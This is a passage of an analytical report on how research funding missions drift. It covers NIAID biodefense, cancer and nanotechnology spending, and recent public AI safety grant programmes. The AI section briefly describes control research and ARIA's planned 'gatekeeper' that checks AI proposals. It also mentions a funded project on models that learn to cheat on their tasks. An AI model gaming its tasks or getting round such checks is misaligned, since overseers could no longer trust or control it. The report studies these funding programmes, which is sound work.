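NIAID's programmes changed in the same direction. In 2014 it set up Centers of Excellence for Translational Research to build on the work of the regional centres. The centres' name no longer included "biodefense", and NIAID's *Emerging Infectious Diseases Research Infrastructure* describes their purpose as countering "emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases". In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, NIAID started the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases (CREID), which studied how viruses pass from wild animals to people, and planned to spend about $82 million on them over five years. Anthony Fauci, still the institute's director, said they would give early warning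 of new diseases and increase "preparedness for future outbreaks", according to the American Hospital Association's *NIH funds establish early-warning network for emerging infectious diseases* (2020).

By then many experts called the whole subject "health security". Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, trace these programmes to the attacks of 2001. Besides weapons, they list natural epidemics, laboratory accidents, major disasters, hospital preparedness and diseases that people share with animals as subjects the programmes had come to include.

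Biodefense is so broad that spending on it is hard to measure. The journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, later renamed *Health Security*, published yearly analyses of federal biodefense budgets that separated programmes concerned only with biodefense from those that also served other purposes. This distinction can greatly change the total. Suppose a government spends $10 million on a smallpox vaccine, $30 million on tracking new viruses and $60 million on preparing hospitals for any disaster. Its biodefense spending is $10 million if only the vaccine counts and $100 million if all three programmes do. If it then gives hospitals another $20 million because of hurricanes, the broader total rises by a fifth, even though spending on the vaccine hasn't changed.

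*The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an academic article on governments' use of medicines for national security, says that the United States had invested about $79 billion in "civilian biodefense research" since 2001. At its 2006 rate of spending, NIAID would have needed 47 years to spend that much. The total must therefore include a lot of spending outside NIAID's programme, and probably a lot that was not for research.

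### Design or drift

NIAID's defenders can argue that the programme was always meant to cover many threats. Its original threat categories and the full name of the regional centres support this claim, and Congress later passed legislation that covered natural outbreaks. They can also argue on practical grounds that a level 3 laboratory can hold a natural strain of plague as easily as a stolen one, and that the same scientists can study both.

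A critic can reply that the 2001 attacks determined the amount of funding. West Nile virus reached New York in 1999, but NIAID's biodefense budget stayed small until the attacks made legislators afraid of terrorists. Officials designing a programme for every infectious threat would presumably have estimated how many laboratories the country needed for those threats, but GAO found that nobody had done so.

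Design therefore seems the better explanation for what the programme covered, and drift for how large it became. Widening the mission also made it harder to tell when the work was finished. An official responsible for biodefense alone might have to explain why the budget was still so high after ten years without an attack, whereas one also responsible for natural diseases would always have another outbreak to prepare for.

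NIAID continued to fund work on anthrax and smallpox alongside its other research, so other goals only partly displaced biodefense. In 2026, its leaders tried to drop biodefense as a goal.

### New labels in 2025 and 2026

The first large cut came in June 2025, when NIH ended the CREID network. According to a report in *Science* reposted in Paul's Newsline's *Trump administration continues its assault on science* (2025), a stop-work order to one of the ten centres said the research was "deemed unsafe for Americans" and a poor use of taxpayers' money, but did not explain the danger. NIH had planned to renew the network that year. One centre, led by the University of Washington, had linked laboratories on several continents that studied viruses such as Zika and Rift Valley fever. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, says the decision halted that centre's work.

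NIAID long had three priorities: HIV; biodefense and pandemic preparedness; and everything else. In January 2026 it replaced them with immunology and infectious diseases that currently affect Americans. Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026) explained the change in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*. Jeffery Taubenberger was NIAID's acting director and Jay Bhattacharya the director of NIH. The three argued that NIAID's work had "clearly neither prevented the pandemic" nor spared Americans from one of the developed world's highest death rates. They thought that nobody could predict the next pandemic, so the best preparation was to treat common infections better.

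In 2005 NIAID had defended biodefense research partly by arguing that it would also help against ordinary infections. Its new leaders were claiming that research on ordinary infections would help biodefense. Both claims are plausible, since a better flu vaccine would help in a flu pandemic, but neither is enough to determine how much research each goal needs. The COVID-19 pandemic is also weak evidence against preparedness research, because the country might have done worse without that research. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's centre on emerging infections, told *Nature* that NIAID's earlier research had helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

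*Nature* also obtained emails with instructions for staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from NIAID's web pages. Employees said NIH's deputy director had ordered a review of grants in those areas. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that few other agencies could pay for such research if NIAID stopped.

Research can continue after its label is dropped. In May, during an Ebola outbreak, senators asked Bhattacharya why so many of NIAID's leaders had gone. Taubenberger had stepped down, and Senator Patty Murray had heard that at least eight of the top ten officials were no longer in their jobs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. Bhattacharya replied that NIAID now focused on diseases "that people actually have, including the hantavirus, including Ebola",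 as HealthDay's *Acting NIAID Chief Steps Down Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Concerns* (2026) reports. NIAID's original list of bioterror threats had placed Ebola in the highest category. A virologist who studies Ebola could have described the same experiments as biodefense in 2003, pandemic preparedness in 2020 and research on a current disease in 2026.

The laboratories also remained in NIAID's plans. In June 2026, four months after *Nature* reported the order to change the web pages, NIAID (2026) forecast $36 million for 12 awards to staff and support the regional laboratories, beginning in fiscal year 2028. Duke's current grant runs out in July 2028. NIAID could still cancel the awards. But it expected to keep paying for buildings it had funded more than twenty years earlier, while CREID, a network of research projects, ended with a stop-work order.

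Budget totals show little about which other projects survived. The administration proposed cutting NIH's 2026 budget by 41 percent, but Congress kept it roughly level. Even so, by early July NIH was 42 days behind its usual pace in committing the money, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). A biodefense grant could therefore be stuck in review even though Congress had provided the money.

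Some biodefense money may now leave NIH altogether. An agreement between NIH and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, came to light in September 2026. The *Interagency Agreement* lets NIH transfer money to the department, which would then award contracts for countermeasures against biological and other weapons, pandemic influenza and emerging infections. NIH would have the final say on products for civilians and the department on products for soldiers. NIH could also have to pay for some of the department's staff. The agreement covers much the same work that NIAID, an NIH institute, had decided to stop prioritizing less than a year earlier.

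An administration spokesperson said the arrangement would help agencies coordinate their response to emergencies such as the Ebola outbreak, according to Common Dreams' *'Outrageous': Pentagon Secretly Working to Divert Billions From National Institutes of Health*. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House committee that writes the budget, called it an attempt to "siphon research funds away from NIH" while the Pentagon was short of money because of the war with Iran. She added that the Pentagon already had its own budget for countermeasures. If NIH's money replaced part of that budget, this would be substitution that benefits the military.

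It is too early to say whether that will happen. Gould (2026), in *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*, reported that nobody outside the agencies knew how much money was involved or what it would buy. In *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds*, Donovan (2026), a critic who used to review government agreements at the State Department, says the text allows "effectively unbounded" transfers. The text does require NIH to place a separate order, with a cost estimate, before any money moves. Those orders would show whether NIH was buying new research or paying for projects the military already had.

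## What the absorbed money achieved

Established fields can do a lot of good with money meant for something else. DeVita made this point about the cancer virus programme, and NIAID made it about biodefense. Their argument could apply to any mission: nobody can predict which research will serve a goal, so an agency may do better to fund the best science in related fields than the stated target.

### When broad spending serves a mission

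The argument is strongest when scientists barely understand the problem. In 1971 no planner could have listed the experiments that would lead to today's targeted cancer drugs, because nobody had shown that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer. NCI's planners invested heavily in viruses as the explanation for cancer and were mostly wrong.

Nearby research is as useful to the mission as targeted research only if it is as likely to help, or if it is much more valuable when it does. Experts often guess wrong about which research will help, but that isn't enough to establish either condition. If one targeted grant in 20 helps the mission and one nearby grant in 50 does, the nearby successes have to be worth two and a half times as much for the two kinds of research to be equally useful.

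The research also has to be work that would not have been done without the new money. A discovery doesn't count as a result of the biodefense budget if that budget only took over the scientist's existing grant from another account. Someone then has to notice a discovery and turn it into a drug, vaccine or policy in time for it to be useful.

### From grants to patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018) provide the best test of how widely the benefits of research spread, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Like Myers, they used the fact that NIH scores applications by field but funds them by disease, so luck matters for applications near an institute's cut-off.

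They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. Suppose five of the applications near NCI's cut-off are about how cells signal to each other, and each asks for $2 million. On average half would win, bringing the field $5 million. If only two win, the field gets $4 million, and the $1 million shortfall has little to do with how promising the field is. The economists compared lucky fields with unlucky ones and counted the patents that followed.

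To connect grants with patents, they found the papers that acknowledged each grant and the company patents that cited those papers or similar ones. They included similar papers to check whether NIH was only paying for research that companies would have done themselves, in which case its funding would not raise the total number of patents in the area.

The data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012. An extra $10 million from NIH led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to more than five. The economics institute NBER summarized an early version of the study in *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), which gave an estimate of 3.1 patents.

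The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents in the disease area that paid for the research and 2.2 in others. These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7, but they suggest that more than half of the benefit went to other diseases. For example, an NCI-funded study of how cells divide in frog embryos might help someone who studies tissue regeneration.

This is good evidence that research has uses its funders did not plan, but it only partly supports the defence of broad spending. Most of the patents that came from the cancer research legislators voted for were for other diseases. Cancer research presumably also gains from other institutes' grants, but it would do so even without a special cancer budget.

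Azoulay and colleagues also left out grants awarded through calls for proposals on narrow topics. Their results therefore show what happens when NIH spends more on ordinary grants, not whether ordinary grants do more than targeted ones. A related paper by Li, Azoulay and Sampat comes closer to answering that question. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that they found no significant difference in how often "basic" and "applied" grants led to patents. This is some evidence against both the view that basic research is useless and the view that it is the better route to a product.

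Patents are also a poor measure of health. Only 2 percent of the company patents in the data concerned drugs that had reached at least the last stage of clinical trials. The study's estimate of 0.08 such patents per $10 million of NIH funding works out to about $125 million for each one. A patent also doesn't measure how well the drug works or how many patients can get it. Patent counts miss research that nobody can patent, such as proof that smoking causes lung cancer or that a popular treatment does not work.

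Larger totals can be even harder to interpret. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved 2010–2019* (Ledley and Cleary, 2023) cites estimates that NIH spent more than $187 billion on research related to 356 new drugs. That is over $500 million per drug, but it includes basic research on the molecules that the drugs act on. The total shows that drug companies depend on public science, but it doesn't show what they would have lost if NIH had spent a little less or chosen different projects.

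### Cancer deaths since 1971

In 1970 a congressional resolution called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the U.S. bicentennial. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) assessed the effort ten years after that deadline. John Bailar was a Harvard biostatistician who had spent much of his career at NCI, and Elaine Smith worked at the University of Iowa.

Annual cancer deaths rose by 56 percent from 1962 to 1982, but the population also grew and aged. After correcting for both, Bailar and Smith found that the death rate still rose by 8.7 percent, from 170.2 to 185.1 per 100,000 people. They preferred this measure to the five-year survival rate that NCI favoured, because doctors were finding more growths that looked like cancer but would never have killed anyone. If 40 out of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer survive for five years, the survival rate is 40 percent. If screening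 then adds 50 people with harmless growths, 90 out of 150 survive and the rate rises to 60 percent, although nobody lives longer.

Bailar and Smith called 35 years of work aimed mainly at treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted to move money into prevention research. They also asked why one approach after another had raised hopes and then disappointed, from chemotherapy screening to virology and immunology, "and perhaps now molecular biology".

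Some colleagues thought Bailar and Smith should have left out lung cancer, since cigarettes were responsible for its rise. Without it, the 8 percent increase in the cancer death rate since 1950 became a 13 percent fall. But Bailar and Smith pointed out that deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had fallen for reasons that had little to do with treatment. When they left those out too, the fall was less than 1 percent.

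One reply to the journal argued that many of the people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, before the new money could have helped them. Another showed that death rates had fallen in every age group under 50. Peter Greenwald, who ran cancer prevention at NCI, objected to judging everything by one number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*. The point about delay was good, and later figures could test it.

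The cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and then began to fall. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997) credited the improvement mainly to fewer cases and earlier detection, and still found the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing". By 2023 the rate was 34 percent below its peak, according to the American Cancer Society. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer if the rate had stayed at its peak. In the 1980s, NCI set a goal of halving the death rate by 2000, but the rate still has not fallen by half.

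Siegel and colleagues attribute the fall to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) reports a modelling study of breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer, which found that prevention and screening averted 4.75 million deaths between 1975 and 2020, more than advances in treatment did. The decline in smoking contributed most. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1964 and 11 percent in 2023. NCI helped pay for some anti-smoking programmes, but much of the decline in smoking came from taxes, warnings and bans.

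Treatment has done better than Bailar expected, though. The death rate from breast cancer has fallen by 44 percent since 1989, and a study that Siegel and colleagues cite attributes about three quarters of the decline to treatment. After two decades without improvement, new drugs for advanced melanoma reduced deaths from the disease by nearly 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. Bailar and Smith were right that prevention would save many lives, but they judged treatment before some of the most important research had produced drugs.

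### Drugs and discoveries from cancer money

Some of those drugs came from the oncogene research that grew out of tumour virology. In 1970 two NIH scientists described a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. Biologists later found that its oncogene had a human counterpart, and that in most patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia the human gene had fused with another and could not switch off. Novartis's imatinib (Gleevec), approved in 2001, blocks the resulting protein. The drug turned a leukaemia that usually killed people within several years into one that most patients can live with.

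Trastuzumab, approved in 1998 for breast cancer, blocks the product of a gene related to an oncogene that Weinberg's group had found in rat tumours. The altered gene that biologists found in a human bladder cancer in 1982 took much longer to lead to a treatment. Sotorasib, the first drug against a protein in the same family as that gene's product, was approved for some lung cancers in 2021. These drugs weaken the charge that biologists took cancer money for questions unrelated to patients.

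The virus programme also helped scientists identify HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, which its planners could not have foreseen. HIV is a retrovirus, a virus that copies its genes from RNA into DNA, like Rous's chicken virus and the mouse leukaemia viruses that NCI had spent years studying. By 1980 scientists could detect the enzyme that does the copying, and Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI had learned to grow human T cells and had found the first human retrovirus. In 1983 a French team isolated HIV by growing T cells and testing for the enzyme. Gallo's group then grew the virus in the quantities needed for a blood test, which became available in 1985. Without the cancer work, scientists would have had to develop much of this during the epidemic.

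The first HIV drug also came from cancer research. A chemist with NCI support made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it failed. In the 1980s, scientists at NCI and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that it worked against HIV, and the FDA approved it in 1987. The search for cancer drugs was the kind of research Lasker had wanted, so directed research can have valuable spillovers too.

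A vaccine against the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer eventually became available in 2006. NCI scientists helped to invent it, but Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany identified the most important of these viruses after the virus programme had ended.

### Biodefense against smallpox and COVID-19

NIAID promised specific products from its biodefense programme, so the programme's successes are easier to identify. One is tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that SIGA Technologies found, with NIAID's support, by testing more than 300,000 compounds. The FDA approved it in 2018. Because smallpox no longer infects anyone, the FDA had to rely on tests in animals infected with related viruses and on safety tests in healthy people. The government stockpiled more than a million courses.

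Researchers have tested tecovirimat in people with mpox, which is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. In a trial with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, those who took the drug did not heal significantly faster than those who took a placebo, according to results announced in 2024. An international trial against a milder strain stopped enrolling patients later that year because it also found no benefit. Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, especially if people take it soon after infection, as the animals did, but nobody can verify that without a smallpox outbreak.

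A newer smallpox vaccine, Jynneos, did better. The government had paid for much of its development because the older vaccine was dangerous for people with weak immune systems. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, American studies estimated that two doses prevented roughly two thirds to nine tenths of cases.

Both products came largely from money aimed at smallpox. They are evidence that directed biodefense research can work, but they do little to justify the broader research that NIAID also called biodefense.

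COVID-19 is a much better example for defenders of broad spending. NIAID put SARS on its priority list after the 2003 outbreak and kept funding coronavirus research after the outbreak ended. Barney Graham's group at NIAID and its university partners worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes the protein a better target for the immune system. They published the method for MERS, a related disease, in 2017, and Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used it in their COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

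One of the translational centres that NIAID set up in 2014 also supported tests of remdesivir against coronaviruses in cells and mice. In a NIAID trial in 2020, the drug cut the median recovery time of hospital patients from 15 days to 10, although a larger international trial found at most a small effect on deaths.

By most estimates, COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives. If biodefense money made them available even a few weeks sooner, that could have justified much of the programme's cost. But Graham worked at a centre the government had set up mainly to find an HIV vaccine, and he and his colleagues developed their approach to the spike protein by studying RSV, a common childhood infection. The vaccines clearly benefited from NIAID's earlier research, but it is far less clear how much its biodefense budget contributed.

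### Nanotechnology's share of the vaccines

In a speech at Caltech in 2000, President Clinton imagined storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and detecting tumours only a few cells across. The first has roughly come true. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and by one common estimate about ten could hold the text of the library's books. But the chip industry was already making memory smaller before the nanotechnology initiative and had strong reason to continue. Doctors still can't routinely find tumours of a few cells.

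Lipid nanoparticles are a more impressive example for supporters of the initiative. These balls of fatty molecules, roughly 100 nanometres across, protect the RNA in the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines and carry it into cells. They fit the official definition of nanotechnology well, and the vaccines would not have worked without something like them.

Most of the work happened elsewhere, however. British scientists described hollow bubbles of similar molecules in the 1960s. Pieter Cullis began studying such molecules at the University of British Columbia in the late 1970s, and companies he helped found developed particles for delivering drugs. In 2018, patisiran became the first approved RNA drug to use lipid nanoparticles. American laboratories, including some at MIT, made important contributions after 2000, and the NNI's budget may have included some of their grants.

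The initiative therefore deserves some of the credit, but probably only a small share. That share is easy to overstate, because the definition of nanotechnology allowed agencies to count existing projects. To measure it, someone would have to trace the important papers and patents back to their grants, as Azoulay and colleagues did, and then check whether agencies had counted those grants as nanotechnology and would have funded them anyway.

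### Chosen successes and lost alternatives

Imatinib and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous because they worked, so using them to justify a programme means choosing from thousands of grants after seeing the results. A fairer test includes every grant, even those that led nowhere. Azoulay and colleagues did this and found that even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. That can still be a good return, since one successful drug can pay for many failures. They roughly estimated that each $10 million in NIH funding led to about $23 million in drug sales.

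A positive return does not show that the money went to the best use. Bailar and Smith thought that prevention would have saved more lives, and the fall in smoking suggests that they were at least partly right. But critics who argue this have to name something NCI could have paid for. It could have spent more on research into how to help smokers quit, but it had no power to raise the tax on cigarettes.

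### What a deadline does to a late discovery

Even the best spillovers were slow.

| Early work | Later use | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| AZT made as a cancer drug, 1964 | Approved for HIV, 1987 | 23 |
| Mouse leukaemia virus described, 1970 | Imatinib approved, 2001 | 31 |
| Altered gene found in bladder cancer, 1982 | Sotorasib approved, 2021 | 39 |
| SARS outbreak prompts coronavirus research, 2003 | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | 17 |

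Clinton warned at Caltech that some of nanotechnology's goals might take twenty years or more, and said this was why the government should pay for the research. He had a point, because few companies can wait that long, but some missions also need results sooner.

Suppose a government expects a fungus to reach its wheat fields in ten years. It can pay breeders to look for resistant wheat, with a 30 percent chance of success by year 8. Or it can fund plant genetics in general, which has a 60 percent chance of leading to resistant wheat, but not until year 25. Protecting the wheat in time is worth $10 billion. The value of each programme is its chance of success multiplied by the losses it would prevent:

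| What the fungus does | Breeding programme | Plant genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is the same whenever the new wheat arrives | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Destroys $500 million of wheat a year from year 10 to year 30 | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Wipes out wheat farming for good in year 10 | $3 billion | 0 |

In the second row, resistant wheat arrives in year 25 and prevents only five years of damage, worth $2.5 billion. Sixty percent of that is $1.5 billion. In the third row, it arrives too late to prevent any damage. The geneticists are equally skilled and equally likely to succeed in all three cases.

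Plant genetics might also lead to better barley and rice. If those were worth $4 billion, genetics would be the better investment overall even in the third case, though the wheat farmers would still be ruined.

In practice the government may not know when the fungus will come. If the fungus would end wheat farming for good but could not arrive before year 8, the breeding programme is still worth $3 billion. Genetics is worth $6 billion multiplied by the chance that the fungus arrives after year 25, so it is the better way to protect the wheat only if that chance is above 50 percent. Two officials who agree about the science could make opposite choices because they disagree about the date.

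Cancer is closest to the second row. It kills people every year, so a drug that takes thirty years to develop still helps later patients, though it comes too late for many earlier ones. In biodefense, no one knows when the next attack will come, and a vaccine that arrives after it may still be useful against a later attack.

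## What public AI safety programmes have funded so far

AI safety researchers worry that a criminal might use a system to plan an attack, that a system might fail in conditions its designers did not expect, or that it might competently pursue a goal they did not intend. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines alignment as developing AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Control research is about preventing harm from a system that is not aligned.

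Researchers in several older fields can reasonably claim to work on AI safety. Robustness researchers try to keep a system working when its inputs are unusual, such as a road sign covered in snow. Security researchers defend systems against attackers, privacy researchers stop them from leaking personal data, and fairness researchers look for bias in automated decisions. Formal verification researchers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A government worried about AI would want some of each. But all these fields existed before governments started to fund AI safety, and researchers can succeed in them without solving the hardest problems in AI safety. For example, a bank could make its loan software fair, private and secure without learning anything about how to supervise a system more capable than the people supervising it.

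### The American programme

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on safe "learning-enabled systems" (systems with a machine-learning component). It ran the programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme was to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 awards of up to $1.5 million each. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

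NSF justified the programme on the grounds that AI systems were rapidly growing and gaining new abilities. The programme sought foundational research that would lead to systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as accuracy. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

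These rules were much stricter than the nanotechnology initiative's range of sizes, but they still covered robustness and reliability in fields from medicine to finance, which many engineers already worked on. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes autonomous systems for control and robotics as the catalyst for the programme, so the programme was close to an established field from the start.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects and published a short summary of each. The table groups the projects by the kind of system named in each summary and puts those with no named system under general methods. The grouping is this report's own.

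| Kind of system | First-named university | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska | 5 |
| General machine-learning methods | Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania (two projects) | 4 |
| Generative AI | Harvard, UCLA | 2 |

Judging by the summaries, all 11 projects fit the programme's stated aim. The Virginia team, for example, planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations and correct the failures it found. But only two projects were clearly about generative AI, the kind of AI that had recently progressed fastest. The Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. The UCLA team wanted to check and enforce limits on what an AI system generates, and hoped to reduce bias and align systems with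 human values.

NSF had included systems that competently achieve "unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent, which let alignment researchers apply, but engineers with no interest in alignment could apply too. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, one Pennsylvania team included robotics experts, and moving its project to the first row would change the counts to six, three and two. NSF did not say how much each project received, so the counts do not show how it divided the money.

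Timing may explain part of the pattern. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only six months before the first deadline. The second round funded at least one project on the large models behind such chatbots. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to two computer scientists at Illinois to monitor, improve and certify the models.

### Britain's grants for society and infrastructure

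The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, for systemic safety, was meant to protect the social systems and critical infrastructure in which people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, universities, businesses and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 applications, and 20 projects won up to £200,000 each, so the total was at most £4 million.

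Two established research funders ran the assessment, with more than 150 outside reviewers. They shortlisted 82 applications for an expert panel, and the institute made the final choice.

The next table sorts the winners by title, with the institute's list of themes as a guide. This sorting is also original.

| Subject of the title | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sector, workplace or public service | 9 | AI agents in judicial decisions |
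| Misinformation or privacy | 4 | Disinformation during security incidents |
| How AI systems choose, interact or run securely | 5 | Cooperation between generative agents |
| Other or unclear | 2 | Investigating AI safety incidents |

The 13 projects in the first two rows fit the aim most clearly. The five in the third row could also help, because a bank that uses AI agents needs to know how those agents behave together. But researchers could study most of the questions in these five projects without choosing a particular bank or hospital.

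A title can also be misleading. "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies" sounds like a financial product, but the project may well study how such a product could fail. To find out, an auditor would need the full application, as GAO did when it checked the government's list of nanotechnology safety projects.

The institute tried to address additionality through a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Proposals had to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants can easily promise this, but the institute would struggle to check it.

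### The Alignment Project

The institute's Alignment Project is larger and has a narrower aim. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders, so only part of its funding is public. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

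For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder in the field and also Transformer's main funder.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those projects shared the whole £27 million, they received an average of £450,000.

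The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two questions: how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security, and how to prevent such actions if a system does attempt them. Few robotics or fairness projects would qualify without substantial changes. At the launch, however, the UK government also said the fund would help AI deliver growth, better public services and high-skilled jobs.

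Although the questions are narrow, the AI Security Institute wanted people from many fields to answer them. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it welcomed both researchers who were "just beginning to explore" the subject and experts who might never have considered it. It arranged its research priorities by discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

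An economist who reads such an invitation can start a new research programme, or keep her old one and write a new introduction for it. The institute took some steps to encourage new programmes. It offered more computing power than most universities can afford, and assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. This support was unusual, since Myers had found that funders did almost nothing to reduce switching costs.

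Canada joined the coalition through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which its government set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute's research programme paid for four of the projects. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, describes two that each received $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another. Bei Jiang planned to estimate how often very rare failures occur in language models, using statistical tools developed in other fields for rare events. Linglong Kong planned to test a statistical method for correcting models that learn to cheat on their tasks.

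The money may not continue in this form. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said it would invite applications for a second round that summer. According to *The Alignment Project*, the institute later thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### How Safeguarded AI changed its aim

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that others might not support. It has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists balancing an electricity grid and improving clinical trials as example applications.

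For a power grid, experts would first write a mathematical model of how it behaves and a specification of what must never happen, such as a blackout. An AI system would then propose ways to run the grid, with evidence that each one met the specification. A separate program would check the evidence and block any proposal that failed. Dalrymple hoped a demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) also promised commercial benefits in businesses that need reliable systems.

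ARIA changed its plan in November 2025, when it was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Ordinary AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that many of the abilities he wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, and ARIA stopped the competition.

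A change of plan moved £18 million, or 31 percent of the programme's budget, to software tools for writing and checking proofs. *Safeguarded AI*, by Dalrymple's successor Ammann, describes the new plan, which is to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs that carry proofs of correctness, with cybersecurity as the first use. One reason Ammann gives for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

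ARIA also dropped a planned second round of grants for power grids and other physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. A new call that closed on 1 July 2026 offered money to teams to verify security-critical software or try to break it.

ARIA maintained that the programme's core mission was still to build mathematical tools for assurance. The programme is still building them, but they were meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI in general mainly through a hoped-for agreement on gatekeepers. Replacing that aim with better cybersecurity is a form of goal displacement, though a much more open one than in nanotechnology, because ARIA published its reasons and the amount of money involved. Dalrymple stopped the competition because he thought the work no longer depended on ARIA's funding, which is a good reason and one for which few managers cancel a grant.

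### What winners had worked on before

Comparing the winners' funded projects with their earlier papers can show whether the money changed what they study. Checking every award this way would take a long time, but a few cases are easy to trace.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a theory grant to Nicola Gambino at the University of Manchester for "Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI". Profunctors belong to category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and Gambino had published on structures built from them in 2008. His method was old, but ARIA chose the task. It had asked for mathematicians who could develop a common language for describing many kinds of systems.

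Naira Hovakimyan, who leads the Illinois project in NSF's first round, specialises in control systems that adapt to unexpected changes. Her award is for "guaranteed tubes". In 2020 she and two colleagues published a method for keeping a robot inside a tube-shaped region around its planned path, and the new project extends this method to systems that learn. Tucker reports that one of her partners is a former member of her laboratory. This looks like the small adjustment that Myers found scientists usually make.

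At Oxford, ARIA funded Thomas Morstyn, an expert on coordinating power systems, to make AI control of flexible electricity use safe enough for grid operators. University of Oxford (2025) says the project could speed up decarbonisation and lower energy bills. Morstyn still works on power systems but brought in Jakob Foerster, who works on groups of AI systems that learn together. Ruth Chang, a philosopher on one of the systemic safety grants, had argued since at least 2002 that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Her project with the roboticist Nick Hawes applies this idea to decisions by AI.

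Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, two economists on the Alignment Project, are well known for studying how the information people receive affects their choices. They now plan to study, among other things, what happens if designers can make an AI system forget. People cannot forget on command, so this is a new question for their field as well as a new example.

In all these cases the researchers kept a familiar method and put it to a new use. That is more than relabelling but less than a complete change of topic. The funders may have wanted this, since the AI Security Institute asked for ideas from other disciplines. However, these cases are not a random sample, and researchers who moved into AI safety from a distant field would be harder to notice.

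### When safety research improves capabilities

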